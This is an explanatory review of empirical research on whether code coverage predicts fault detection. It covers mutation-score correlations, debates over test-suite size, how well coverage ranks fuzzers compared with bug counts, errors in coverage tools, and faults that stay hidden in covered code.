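Statement coverage predicted mutation scores best, with a τ of 0.82 and an R² of 0.94. R² is the share of the variation in mutation scores that a straight-line formula based on coverage accounts for. On average, a suite's mutation score was 0.87 times its statement coverage, so a suite with 80% coverage would kill about 70% of the mutants. Gopinath and colleagues made the line pass through zero because a suite that runs no code kills no mutants. Statistical software often reports a higher R² for such a line than for an ordinary one, so τ is the safer figure. For suites generated automatically by a tool called Randoop, τ was only 0.54.

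Test suite size had little effect in the study by Gopinath and colleagues. They left it out of their main model because it closely tracked project size, which did not improve the prediction from statement coverage. When they used suite size instead of project size, it mattered only for branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that a variable can look unimportant when it is added to a model that already contains a closely related one. The same suite size also means different things in different projects, since a hundred tests might cover all of a small library and almost none of a database.

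Coverage and mutation scores are linked partly because a test suite can kill only the mutants in statements it runs. In a simple model from Gopinath and colleagues, a program has n statements with k mutants each. A suite that runs a fraction c of the statements reaches c × n × k of the n × k mutants, and if it kills all of those, its mutation score equals its coverage. In their data, the number of mutants did rise almost in proportion to the number of statements. Real faults are less evenly spread, and Inozemtseva and Holmes note that most of them tend to be in a few components of a program. A suite could cover 90% of the statements and still miss the part with most of the faults, so correlations based on mutants may overstate how well coverage predicts the detection of real faults.

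A year earlier, Gligoric, Groce and colleagues, in *Comparing Non-adequate Test Suites using Coverage Criteria*, had compared suites within each of 26 Java and C programs, most of them small. They built some suites by adding random tests until coverage reached a randomly chosen level, and others by drawing 100 suites of each size from 1 to 50 tests. The average τ between branch coverage and mutation score was 0.76 with the first method and 0.65 with the second.

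For the large programs, they estimate that coverage ranked two suites correctly at least 80% of the time. Stricter criteria were again no better. One of them, which counts every distinct path through each method and treats each number of loop iterations as a separate path, did worst on 11 programs with one way of building suites and on 12 with the other.

Gligoric and colleagues also found that size alone was a very poor predictor, with τ typically below 0.25. This seems to contradict Inozemtseva and Holmes, but most of the 26 programs were small and had automatically generated tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes report that in the Gligoric study and a follow-up thesis, size alone predicted mutation scores well for the four largest programs, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.96. How much size matters evidently depends on the programs and on where the tests come from. Gligoric and colleagues included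 many suites of each size but calculated τ across all sizes together, so their figures don't show how well coverage predicts mutation scores among suites of equal size.

*Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness* (Kochhar, Thung and Lo, 2015) used real bugs instead of mutants. It found a moderate correlation between coverage and the number of bugs detected in HTTPClient, a library for web requests, and a strong one in Rhino, a JavaScript engine. Two programs are too few to settle the question, but the result makes it less likely that the correlation comes only from how researchers make mutants.

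| Study | Programs | Suites | Faults | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gligoric and colleagues | 26 in Java and C | up to 5,000 per program | mutants | average τ of 0.65 to 0.76 for branch coverage |
| Inozemtseva and Holmes | 5 in Java | 31,000 random samples | mutants | τ of 0.79 to 0.95, usually moderate at equal size |
| Gopinath and colleagues | over 200 in Java | the developers' own, one per project | mutants | τ of 0.82 for statement coverage |
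| Kochhar and colleagues | HTTPClient and Rhino | suites for each program | real bugs | moderate for one program, strong for the other |

### The case against fixing the size

Chen, Holmes, Gopinath and colleagues argue that researchers should not draw random test suites of a fixed size, partly because developers don't build suites that way. Developers write tests to check a new feature, reproduce a bug or reach code that no test runs yet, without aiming for a particular number of tests. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, because a developer can merge ten checks into one test or split them into ten tests without changing what the suite detects.

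The experiment also can't establish causation. Larger suites may have higher coverage and detect more faults without any direct link between coverage and detection. Alternatively, developers may add tests to raise coverage, and the extra faults may turn up in the newly covered code. In that case, holding the number of tests fixed removes much of the effect the researchers want to measure. A third possibility is that developers who care about testing write more tests and better ones. All three explanations fit the table of twelve suites above.

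*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* gives an example that favors the second explanation. Copying every test in a suite doubles its size but raises neither its coverage nor the number of faults it detects. Improving the existing tests so that they run more code can raise both without adding any tests. The example shows that the number of tests has no effect by itself, but a new test may still contribute something besides coverage.

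Fixing the size also leaves little variation in coverage. In the invented table, coverage runs from 30% to 77% overall but only from 70% to 77% among the suites of 100 tests. If size completely determined coverage, all suites of the same size would have the same coverage, and no correlation could be calculated among them.

The other statistical problem arises when the outcome is a single real fault, which a suite either detects or misses. The usual correlation coefficient cannot reach 1 when one variable is a yes or no and the other is continuous. If the continuous variable follows a normal distribution, the highest possible value is

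```
r_max = exp(−z²/2) / sqrt(2π × p × (1 − p))
```

where p is the share of suites that detect the fault and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If half of the suites detect the fault, the maximum is about 0.8. If 90% or 10% do, it is 0.58.

The share p depends heavily on the size of the suites. If a pool has N tests, K of which detect the fault, a random suite of n tests detects it with probability

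```
p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
```

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tests from N. Chen and colleagues work through a fault in the Closure compiler for which 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect the fault. A random suite with a tenth of the tests detects it 91% of the time, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. The correlation they observed between mutation score and detection was 0.31. When they let the size vary from 0% to 20% of the pool, it was 0.70. The lower ceiling explains part of that gap, and someone unaware of it might blame the whole gap on size.

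Differences in test suite size do not simply inflate the correlation between coverage and fault detection, because fixing the size raised the correlation for one fault in another program, Lang. Only one test in the pool could detect that fault. The correlation was 0.39 when size varied and between 0.57 and 0.70 at four fixed sizes.

These calculations seriously weaken the 2018 result of Papadakis and colleagues, which concerned single faults. They don't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who ranked suites by the share of thousands of mutants they killed, but the objections about cause and the narrow range of coverage do. Their result for suites of equal size is still valid for the narrow question of whether a random suite with slightly more coverage than another of the same size is likely to be better. It does not show that the number of tests matters more than coverage, although Wilson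 (2021) draws that conclusion from it in a review also called *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, published a year after Chen and colleagues' critique.

### Choosing tests by their coverage

Chen and colleagues propose selecting tests by coverage first and accounting for suite size afterward. Starting with an empty suite, they go through the developers' tests in random order and add each test that covers something new, until the suite covers everything the developers' full set of tests covers. After each addition, they record the number of tests and whether the suite detects the fault. They then compare each suite with a random suite of the same size, and with a suite built the same way except that each added test must kill a new mutant instead of covering new code.

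The experiment was run 100 times for each of 231 real faults. On average, suites chosen for coverage detected more faults than random suites of the same size. They also did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants, until there was no new code left to cover. After that, choosing tests to kill mutants was more useful. The best approach at every size was to choose tests by coverage first, then switch to mutants once no test could add coverage.

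This is better evidence for coverage than a correlation, because the experiment selected tests by coverage and compared the resulting suites with others of the same size. However, every pool already contained a test that detected the fault. The experiment therefore shows that coverage helps pick good tests from an existing collection, but not whether developers who write new tests to raise coverage will find more faults.

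Chen and colleagues also propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, which shows how closely a test goal, such as covering a branch or killing a mutant, is tied to a particular fault. It is the share of the tests meeting the goal that also detect the fault:

```
coupling(g, f) = (tests that meet g and detect f) / (tests that meet g)
```

Suppose the pool for the division function has ten tests, with a = 1 and b from 0 to 9. All ten take the branch for a > 0, but only (1, 0) causes the division by zero, so the coupling between the branch and the fault is 0.1. A tester who picks one of these tests at random to cover the branch has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. A goal that only (1, 0) could meet would have a coupling of 1.

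Most goals concern code unrelated to a given fault, so Chen and colleagues take the highest coupling among all the goals. They can compute this from a table of which tests meet which goals and which detect the fault, without simulating thousands of suites. Across the 231 faults, the highest coupling was close to the probability that a suite meeting all the goals detects the fault.

### Comparing suites, judging one suite and setting a target

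A large difference in coverage between two test suites for the same program is fairly good evidence of which one detects more faults. A difference of one or two percentage points between suites of equal size is much weaker evidence, and in a program like Joda Time it may mean nothing. Researchers using coverage to compare two test-generating tools should give both the same amount of time, as Chen and colleagues recommend, instead of the same number of tests. Statement or branch coverage is enough for this purpose, since the stricter criteria take more effort to measure and did not consistently predict fault detection better.

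For a single suite, low coverage is more informative than high coverage. A suite that runs 30% of a program cannot detect faults in the other 70%. Coverage separates poor suites from decent ones better than it separates decent ones from excellent ones. Among the 41 projects in Gopinath and colleagues' sample with at least 80% statement coverage, τ between coverage and mutation score was 0.46, compared with 0.82 for the whole sample. Ignoring ties, the chance that the suite with higher coverage also has the higher mutation score is 0.5 + τ/2, which is 91% for the whole sample and 73% for those 41 projects.

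*Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) analyzed 16,000 bug reports and fixes for SAP HANA, a large commercial database. It found that developers later discovered fewer bugs in covered code than in uncovered code, after adjusting for the amount of each. This gives some support for using coverage to find neglected parts of a program. However, the study examined only one program, and its developers may have taken more care in other ways with the code they tested.

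The case for a percentage target is much weaker. Chen and colleagues took suites that detected a fault and removed tests while keeping coverage at its maximum. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault. When they instead removed tests in a way that let the suites kill all the same mutants, most suites still detected the fault. A team that stops adding tests once it reaches its coverage target may therefore leave out the tests that would have found the fault.

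Inozemtseva and Holmes extend this criticism to aviation, where the US standard for the most critical software requires full coverage under a criterion close to modified condition coverage. They suggest that this rule may add expense without improving quality. Their data provide little evidence about the rule, because even the developers' full suites reached at most 70% modified condition coverage in any of the five programs. Some of the earlier studies they list found that detection improves mainly at very high coverage, which the random suites in their own study seldom reached.

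## Whether coverage predicts the bugs a fuzzer finds

Researchers often compare fuzzers by how much code each one covers, because most programs contain too few bugs to rank fuzzers by the bugs they find. This makes sense only if fuzzers that cover more code also tend to find more bugs. The dispute over test suite size matters less here, because researchers run every fuzzer for the same number of hours. But even when coverage correlates very strongly with the number of bugs found, the two measures can rank fuzzers differently.

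### Correlation, agreement and concordance

Suppose a fuzzer has covered 8,000 branches and found one bug after an hour, 8,600 branches and three bugs after six hours, and 9,000 branches and six bugs after 23 hours. Coverage and bugs have a perfect rank correlation over this campaign (one run of a fuzzer on one program). But both are running totals that can never fall, so almost any fuzzer that makes progress will show a strong correlation. We can't use the correlation to judge whether this fuzzer is better than another that covers 9,500 branches and finds four bugs.

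For that we need agreement, which is how far two measures put the same fuzzers in the same order. Suppose researchers have a benchmark, meaning a fixed collection of programs for comparing tools. They split it at random into two halves and rank five fuzzers on each half, with these invented results:

| Fuzzer | Coverage, half 1 | Bugs, half 1 | Coverage, half 2 | Bugs, half 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
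| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The usual formula for agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

```
agreement = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of fuzzers and d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Like Kendall's τ, the result runs from −1 to 1. In half 1, the ranks by coverage and by bugs differ by 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1. Fuzzer A, for example, ranks first for coverage but third for bugs. The squares of the differences add up to 10, so the agreement is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

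Concordance is how closely two rankings by the same measure agree when they come from different programs. In the table, it is 0.9 for coverage but only 0.3 for bugs. If rankings by bugs differ this much between programs, we can't expect rankings by coverage to agree closely with all of them.

### Ten fuzzers on 24 programs

Böhme and colleagues took their 24 programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes about 500 open-source projects. They ran the fuzzers and then worked out which bugs had turned up, rather than planting bugs or listing known ones in advance. A list of known bugs favors the tools that originally found them.

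The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports, most of them duplicates. Software grouped the reports that had the same type of crash and the same three function calls at the top of the stack. That left 409 groups, which two engineers merged by hand into 235 bugs.

Within campaigns, the correlation between branches covered and bugs found averaged 0.91 over the 17 programs in which any fuzzer found a bug. It ranged from 0.61 for libgit2, a version-control library, to more than 0.99 for arrow, a data-processing library. Both counts are running totals that can only rise during a campaign, so the high average is weak evidence that coverage is a good way to compare fuzzers.

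Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on each program by branches and by bugs, using average results over 20 campaigns. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.50. When they replaced branch coverage with AFL's count of edges or paths, agreement fell to 0.38.

A figure of 0.50 looks less poor when compared with how well two measures of the same thing agree. Rankings by number of bugs and by time to the first bug agreed at 0.67, and rankings by branches covered and by AFL's edge count agreed at 0.74.

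Rankings also don't show how large the differences are, so two adjacent fuzzers may differ by a single branch. Böhme and colleagues therefore compared all 45 pairs of fuzzers on each program to see which was better. They counted a program only if the difference between the two fuzzers was statistically significant, and a pair only if it had at least three such programs.

They measured agreement within pairs with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

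```
kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the share of programs on which the two measures favor the same fuzzer, and p_e is the share we would expect by chance. Suppose the measures agree on 18 of 20 programs, and each favors the first fuzzer on 16 of them. Then p_o is 0.9, p_e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Kappa is lower than p_o because both measures usually favor the first fuzzer, so much of their agreement would be expected by chance.

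| Differences that had to be significant | Kappa | Programs with opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.05 | 0.53 | 11% |
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.001 | 0.33 | 14% |
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.87 | 4% |
| Coverage only, p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.39 | 18% |

These rows compare branch coverage with the number of bugs. With other measures of coverage and bug finding, the verdicts also usually differed on 10% to 20% of programs.

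The 0.87 is the most favorable result for coverage, but only 11 of the 45 pairs met its conditions. Kappa also falls before it rises as the threshold gets stricter, which suggests that some of the jump is due to chance. A researcher who relies on coverage because the fuzzers found no bugs can't check whether the difference in bugs is significant. The last row is the relevant one for that researcher, and in it even a very clear lead in coverage pointed to the wrong fuzzer on almost a fifth of the programs.

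Longer campaigns did not bring the two measures into closer agreement, and running more than 20 campaigns per fuzzer and program helped very little. The number of programs mattered much more. With five randomly chosen programs, agreement on the ranking could be anywhere from negligible to very strong, so Böhme and colleagues recommend using at least ten.

They also checked whether random variation in coverage could explain the disagreement. They drew two random sets of 20 campaigns from the 60 for each fuzzer and program, and the coverage rankings from the two sets agreed very strongly. They did not report the same check for bugs.

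### Bugs compared with bugs

In *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), Madadi, Lee and colleagues, a team that includes Böhme, examined how well rankings by bugs agree with one another. They borrowed a method from psychology called split-half reliability, which tests whether two halves of a questionnaire give similar results. For a measure m, such as branches covered, they calculated

```
concordance(m) = average of agreement(rank by m on B1, rank by m on B2)
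```

where B1 and B2 are two random halves of the benchmark and the average is over up to 10,000 splits. To get one ranking per half, they ranked the fuzzers on each program, averaged each fuzzer's ranks and then ranked the averages.

They also calculated how well coverage on one half predicts the bug ranking on the other:

```
prediction = average of agreement(rank by coverage on B1, rank by bugs on B2)
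```

In the invented table, the agreement between coverage on half 1 and bugs on half 2 is 0.7, while the agreement between bugs on the two halves is only 0.3. Coverage on half 1 is therefore a better predictor than bugs on half 1 of which fuzzers find the most bugs on half 2.

Madadi and colleagues applied these formulas to two benchmarks, FuzzBench and Magma. FuzzBench is Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and they used its 2022 data for nine of the ten fuzzers and 16 benchmark programs. Magma puts 138 known bugs back into recent versions of nine programs and adds checks that report when a fuzzer triggers one. They ran eight fuzzers on 18 Magma test setups, again with 20 campaigns of 23 hours each.

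| First half ranked by | Second half ranked by | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted how fuzzers would rank by bugs found on unseen programs much better than bug counts did. The bug counts, rather than a weakness of coverage, may therefore explain much of why coverage and bugs agreed only moderately in the 2022 result. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well.

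The 0.63 and the earlier 0.50 come from different calculations, so the higher figure is not an improvement. Böhme and colleagues compared rankings on individual programs, whereas Madadi and colleagues first averaged the ranks over half a benchmark, which smooths out the peculiarities of each program.

Averaging over programs matters a great deal for both bug and coverage rankings. When FuzzBench rankings from one program were compared with those from another, the concordance for bugs was 0.07, so a fuzzer's rank on one program barely predicted its rank on the next. The concordance for coverage was 0.31, and it rose above 0.7 with five programs on each side of the comparison.

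A more consistent measure also requires less testing. On FuzzBench, six of the 16 programs were enough to reproduce the full coverage ranking with an agreement of 0.9, while the bug ranking needed 13. With all 16 programs but shorter campaigns, the coverage ranking reached that agreement after one hour and the bug ranking after 21 hours.

### Why a few bugs make a noisy yardstick

Suppose fuzzer X finds any given bug with probability 0.6 and fuzzer Y with probability 0.5. If a program has one bug, the chance that only X finds it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the chance that only Y finds it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The other half of the time, they tie. With 100 independent bugs, X would find more bugs than Y about nine times in ten.

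Real programs are often closer to the first case. Among the FuzzBench programs that Madadi and colleagues used, aspell, libhtp and zstd each had one known bug but thousands of branches to cover. Repeating the campaigns gives a better estimate of how often each fuzzer finds that one bug, but it can't show how the fuzzers would do on the many other bugs the program might have had.

Ties probably added avoidable noise to the bug rankings. A program qualified for the FuzzBench analysis if at least 30% of the fuzzers found a bug in it, so several fuzzers could tie at zero bugs. Madadi and colleagues ranked tied fuzzers in random order, which doesn't reflect any difference between them. Coverage rankings have less of this problem because coverage totals run into the thousands and rarely tie.

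Some of the apparent noise may also come from fuzzers specializing in certain programs. Madadi and colleagues found in the FuzzBench data that a fuzzer could excel on one program and do badly on another. A fuzzer that came first on one half of the benchmark often came fourth to sixth on the other. Split-half reliability cannot distinguish chance from real differences of this kind. If fuzzers do specialize, adding programs will make the average ranking steadier, but it may still be a poor guide to the best fuzzer for a particular program.

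### Consistent rankings can still be wrong

The concordance of 0.84 for coverage on FuzzBench shows only that the ranking is repeatable. A repeatable ranking can still be useless. For example, ranking fuzzers by the length of their names would give a concordance of 1, because the order would be the same on every half of every benchmark. Evidence that the coverage ranking is related to finding bugs has to come from the last row of the table, where the agreement is 0.63 and 0.61.

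A standard correction from psychology estimates how closely two measures would agree if neither were noisy. It divides their observed agreement by the square root of the product of their concordances. This gives 0.61/√(0.78 × 0.60), or about 0.89, for Magma and 1.13 for FuzzBench. Real agreement can't exceed 1, so the method is too rough to take literally with so few fuzzers. Madadi and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it supports their suspicion that noise explains much of the gap between the coverage and bug rankings.

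The result applies to a narrow range of tools and bugs. Nearly all the fuzzers were coverage-guided, the programs were in C and C++, and the bug detectors mostly caught crashes and memory errors. Coverage might be a worse guide to bugs that make a program return a wrong answer without crashing. Each bug in Magma also comes with an explicit check for the condition that triggers it, and Böhme and colleagues warn that turning bugs into conditions in the code can bias a study of how coverage relates to bug finding.

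The studies also compare fuzzers with one another. Even if ranking the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found gave exactly the same order, a developer could not learn from it how many bugs remain in a program after the best fuzzer has finished.

### Repeating the same comparison

*The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be more cautious about coverage. It compared nine FuzzBench experiments from April to June 2021, which all used identical versions of 11 fuzzers and 22 programs. For each program, the researchers ranked the fuzzers by median coverage in every experiment. The ranking stayed the same across all nine experiments for only one program, the image library libpng. In one case, a fuzzer fell from second place to ninth when the experiment was repeated on another day.

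On curl, a tool for transferring data, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ in the May 25 experiment and lost to it in the May 29 one. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments, with the customary 20 campaigns per fuzzer, could have reported either fuzzer as the better one.

This can be consistent with the strong concordance for coverage, because an unchanged ranking is a very strict test. If two neighbors among 11 fuzzers swap places, the ranking has changed, but the agreement between the old and new orders is still 0.99. If one fuzzer falls from second to ninth and the seven below it each move up a place, the agreement is 0.75. Averaging ranks over many programs also cancels out many of these changes.

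Some of the changes are also trivial. On jsoncpp, a library for reading data files, five of the fuzzers had average coverage between 638 and 641 regions of code, so a difference of one or two regions could reorder them. Because a ranking on one program can depend on differences too small to matter, researchers should report the coverage figures alongside the ranks.

Runs of the same fuzzer can still differ when its random numbers are fixed. Fuzzers descended from AFL spend more effort on fast inputs, so a tiny timing difference can change which input they mutate next, and with it every later step. Zhang and colleagues traced another case to a system call in Bloaty, a program that analyzes the size of other programs. The call occasionally failed, which changed the edges Bloaty followed on the same input. AFL++ therefore kept the input in some runs and discarded it in others, and the campaigns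 diverged within seconds.

They also give an approximate formula for the number of campaigns needed to detect an improvement:

```
n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 × CV)) − 0.5)²
```

P is the percentage improvement over the older fuzzer, and CV is the standard deviation of that fuzzer's results as a percentage of their mean. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real improvement, and it holds only when n is at least 10.

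If results vary by 5%, detecting a 5% improvement takes about 27 campaigns per fuzzer, and detecting a 2% improvement takes about 145. For most programs in the 2021 data, coverage varied by less than 10%. Twenty campaigns were enough to distinguish 55% of fuzzer pairs, but even the 100 or more available were too few for 15% of pairs.

More campaigns would help with random variation, but instead of running thousands of them, Zhang and colleagues suggest a small pilot experiment to find the programs on which fuzzers differ clearly. This saves computing time but could favor programs that suit one kind of fuzzer, so the choice of programs would need its own justification.

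### Errors in the coverage figures

Repeating an experiment does not remove errors in how the coverage tool counts. FuzzBench collects the inputs that each fuzzer saved and runs them through a separate copy of the program compiled to record coverage. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) found possible errors at every stage of this process.

In SQLite, a database program, the tool reported that one branch had run about 18 quintillion times. To save time, the compiler can count how often the program checks a condition and how often the condition is true, then subtract to find how often it is false. Here, several threads updated the counters at once and some updates were lost. The tool recorded 1,534 checks but 1,535 true results, so the count for the false branch was −1. The computer stored this as 2^64 − 1, which is about 18 quintillion, so the tool counted the branch as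 covered even though it might never have run.

In HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, coverage depended on the order of the inputs. Its test setup deliberately makes some memory requests fail, using a random number generator that isn't reset between inputs. An input may therefore reach the error-handling code only if certain other inputs ran before it. FuzzBench runs the saved inputs in order of size instead of the order the fuzzer made them. When Holl and colleagues restarted the program before each input, the same inputs produced noticeably different coverage.

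A counting rule can also change how fuzzers rank. A C++ compiler can turn one piece of source code, called a template, into several versions for different types of data. By default, the coverage tool combines these versions into one summary. Under this rule, the fuzzer LibAFL led AFL++ on HarfBuzz by 11,073 branches to 10,920. When Holl and colleagues counted every version separately, AFL++ led by 21,044 to 21,042.5 (the figures are medians of ten campaigns). The second lead is so small that the fuzzers are effectively tied, but a ranking would still put AFL++ first.

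Crashes could cause a more serious bias. The standard tool saves its coverage data only when the program exits normally, so it can lose data from the runs that find bugs. FuzzBench includes a fix. When Holl and colleagues removed the fix on Bloaty, LibAFL lost much more coverage than Honggfuzz. Across ten campaigns, LibAFL had saved 409 crashing inputs and Honggfuzz had saved two. A benchmark without the fix could therefore penalize a fuzzer for finding crashes.

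These preliminary experiments cover three of FuzzBench's 23 programs. They show that the errors can change a close ranking, but they don't yet show how many published comparisons are affected. A consistent error could raise concordance, because it would push the ranking the same way on both halves of a benchmark.

### Programs and starting inputs

Even with perfect measurements, the result would depend on the inputs the fuzzers started with. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) ran four fuzzers on lcms, a color-management library, and changed only the source of those inputs.

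| Place by coverage | Inputs made by libFuzzer | Inputs made by AFL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AFL++ | Entropic |
| 2 | Entropic | libFuzzer |
| 3 | AFL | AFL++ |
| 4 | libFuzzer | AFL |

A random AFL campaign had an 85% chance of covering more code than a random libFuzzer campaign when both used inputs from libFuzzer, but less than a 1% chance when both used inputs from AFL. All four fuzzers did worse with AFL's inputs, and the results for AFL and AFL++ got worse by the most. A likely reason is that a fuzzer gains less from inputs similar to those it would have made itself, because they already cover the code it is good at reaching.

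In a larger experiment, Wolff and colleagues ran the same four fuzzers on 11 programs. They varied the starting inputs from one trial to the next but gave all the fuzzers the same inputs within each trial. AFL++ did relatively better on larger programs and libFuzzer relatively worse. From the smallest program to the largest, AFL++'s rank improved by about one place and libFuzzer's fell by about one.

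Moving one place in the ranking is a substantial change when there are only four fuzzers. A benchmark of mostly small programs could therefore produce a different winner from one of large programs, and each result could be correct for its own collection. The effect of the starting inputs also varied by program. As the initial coverage increased, AFL++ improved relative to Entropic on an image library but got worse on a library for capturing network traffic.

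Developers can make this problem worse by tuning a fuzzer to the programs they test it on. Wolff and colleagues report that people ran more than 100 FuzzBench experiments with AFL++ in two years, which raised concerns about overfitting. Böhme and colleagues recommend developing a fuzzer on one set of programs, evaluating it on another, and reporting both coverage and bugs.

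## Why covered code can still hide bugs

Coverage partly predicts which test suites and fuzzers find more bugs, but high coverage doesn't show that a program has few bugs left, because coverage measures only which lines ran. For a test to expose a fault in a line it runs, the fault must also make part of the program's state wrong, such as the value of a variable. The wrong value must then carry through to the output, and the oracle must notice it there.

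The following invented function calculates a delivery fee from a parcel's weight. Members should get a discount of 5, but the programmer subtracted the weight instead.

```
cost = 2 * weight
if member:
    cost = cost - weight      # should be cost - 5
if cost < 4:
    cost = 4
return cost
```

| Weight | Member | Fee returned | Correct fee | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 20 | 20 | the faulty line doesn't run |
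| 5 | yes | 5 | 5 | the line runs, but the weight happens to equal the discount |
| 3 | yes | 4 | 4 | the cost is wrong (3 instead of 1), but the minimum fee hides it |
| 10 | yes | 10 | 15 | the output is wrong |

The first three tests run every statement and every branch, and they all pass. The fourth exposes the fault only if the oracle checks that the fee is 15. A crash detector would miss it. A mutation score is more demanding than coverage because a suite kills a mutant only if some test runs the changed code, gets a different result because of the change, and fails.

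### Reached and triggered bugs in Magma

The Magma benchmark (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) puts known bugs back into real programs and records parts of this chain separately. A fuzzer reaches a bug when it runs the faulty code, and triggers the bug when the input also meets the condition that makes the code go wrong. It detects the bug only if it then flags a failure. Using `if` statements to check for these events would have added new branches for the fuzzers to find, which could have helped them, so Hazimeh and colleagues wrote the checks as memory writes that add no branches.

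Seven fuzzers each ran ten times on each of seven programs, for 24 hours per run. Together the fuzzers reached 74 of the 118 bugs but triggered only 43, leaving 31 reached but not triggered. Some of those 31 may be impossible to trigger in the current versions of the programs. Only 54 of the 118 bugs came with an input proven to trigger them, so at most 11 of the 31 were known to be triggerable.

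The time fuzzers took to trigger bugs after reaching them is clearer evidence. Every fuzzer reached one bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, within 10 seconds, but they took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. The fuzzers triggered only three bugs as soon as they reached them.

One bug in the image library libpng resembles the division by zero in the 10/x example, but is much harder to trigger. The library multiplies an image's width by its number of color channels, adds 1, and later divides by the result. For an ordinary color image with three channels, the result is zero only if the width is 1,431,655,765 pixels. Three times that width, plus 1, is 2^32, which doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the value wraps around to 0. Any normal image of this type runs the same line without a problem. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug.

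A newer version of the benchmark shows a similar gap. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, report that three fuzzers reached 77 of 127 bugs in 24 hours and triggered 43. Among the 57 bugs carried over from older versions, the fuzzers reached 91% and triggered 34%.

A fuzzer can also trigger a bug without detecting it. In another libpng bug, two ways of getting the size of an image's color table can return different values. Three of the fuzzers triggered this bug in an average of 16 seconds or less, but it doesn't cause a crash, and no standard error detector can identify the mismatch as an error.

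### Code that nobody wrote

If a programmer forgets to handle a case, a coverage tool has no line to mark as untested. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, examines real faults in the software for an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to patients. The software could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. It also issued therapy alarms without checking whether the pump was in therapy. Most of the ten faults were omissions like these or cases where the specification left the correct behavior unclear.

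Heartbleed, a serious security hole in OpenSSL, also came from a missing check. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, explain that a message's sender stated its length, and the server copied that many bytes into its reply. An attacker could state a length greater than the actual one and receive whatever lay next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords and private keys. A message with a correctly stated length runs exactly the same code. Groce and colleagues conclude that test suites able to expose Heartbleed would probably have the same statement and branch coverage as suites that could not.

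Testers can reduce this problem by also measuring coverage of the specification. They list the required behaviors and check that each has a test, so a requirement that the programmer forgot still appears on the list. This works only if the specification includes the case, and some of the infusion pump's faults were in cases where its specification did not define the correct behavior.

### Code that runs but goes unchecked

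A test can run a line without checking anything the line does. If a test calls a function that updates an account and writes a log entry, but checks only the balance, the logging code counts as covered even if the entry is wrong. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2025) warn in *Where Tests Fall Short* that statement coverage alone may lead to detecting only 10% of faults.

*Checked coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2013) proposes counting a statement only if it runs and influences a result that the oracle checks. A tool can find these statements by tracing backward from the checked value through the steps that produced it. In the account example, this measure includes the statements that compute the balance but not the logging statements. A test that checks nothing has zero checked coverage, however much code it runs.

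In experiments on seven open-source projects, Schuler and Zeller found that checked coverage was a reliable sign of how well tests check results, and was more sensitive to weak checks than mutation testing. Checked coverage also takes much less computation. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, a software vendor's account of its own study, reports that mutation testing made test runs up to 2,700 times slower.

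Measuring what tests check can help developers find bugs. Vanoverberghe (2012) describes a related measure, state coverage, and its use on DSA, a library of data structures. Adding checks to raise the library's state coverage exposed several bugs, along with seven properties that the existing tests had checked poorly or not at all.

This weakens ordinary coverage more for some tests than for others. Teamscale found that unit tests, which test small parts of a program in isolation, checked 82% to 98% of the methods they ran. For such tests, coverage is therefore a fairly good sign that a method was checked, though a test may check one result of a method and ignore the others. The same isn't true of a fuzzer that looks only for crashes, because it never checks whether the program's output is right.

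Code can hide a fault even when a test runs it and checks its result. *Lecture 3*, a set of university lecture notes on checked coverage, gives the example of a function that should add up a list of numbers, but whose loop skips the first one. A test with the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 still passes, because the skipped number is 0 and the sum is 10 either way.

### Code that no test can reach

Dead code makes coverage percentages too low, and testers usually can't tell by how much. But Gay and colleagues worked with systems small and simple enough for a model checker, a tool that can examine every possible behavior of a finite system. They used the checker to generate tests guaranteed to reach the highest possible coverage.

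On the part of the infusion pump that handles alarms, tests could achieve at most 91.85% decision coverage, a measure similar to branch coverage. Random tests achieved 69.33%, which is about 75% of the achievable maximum.

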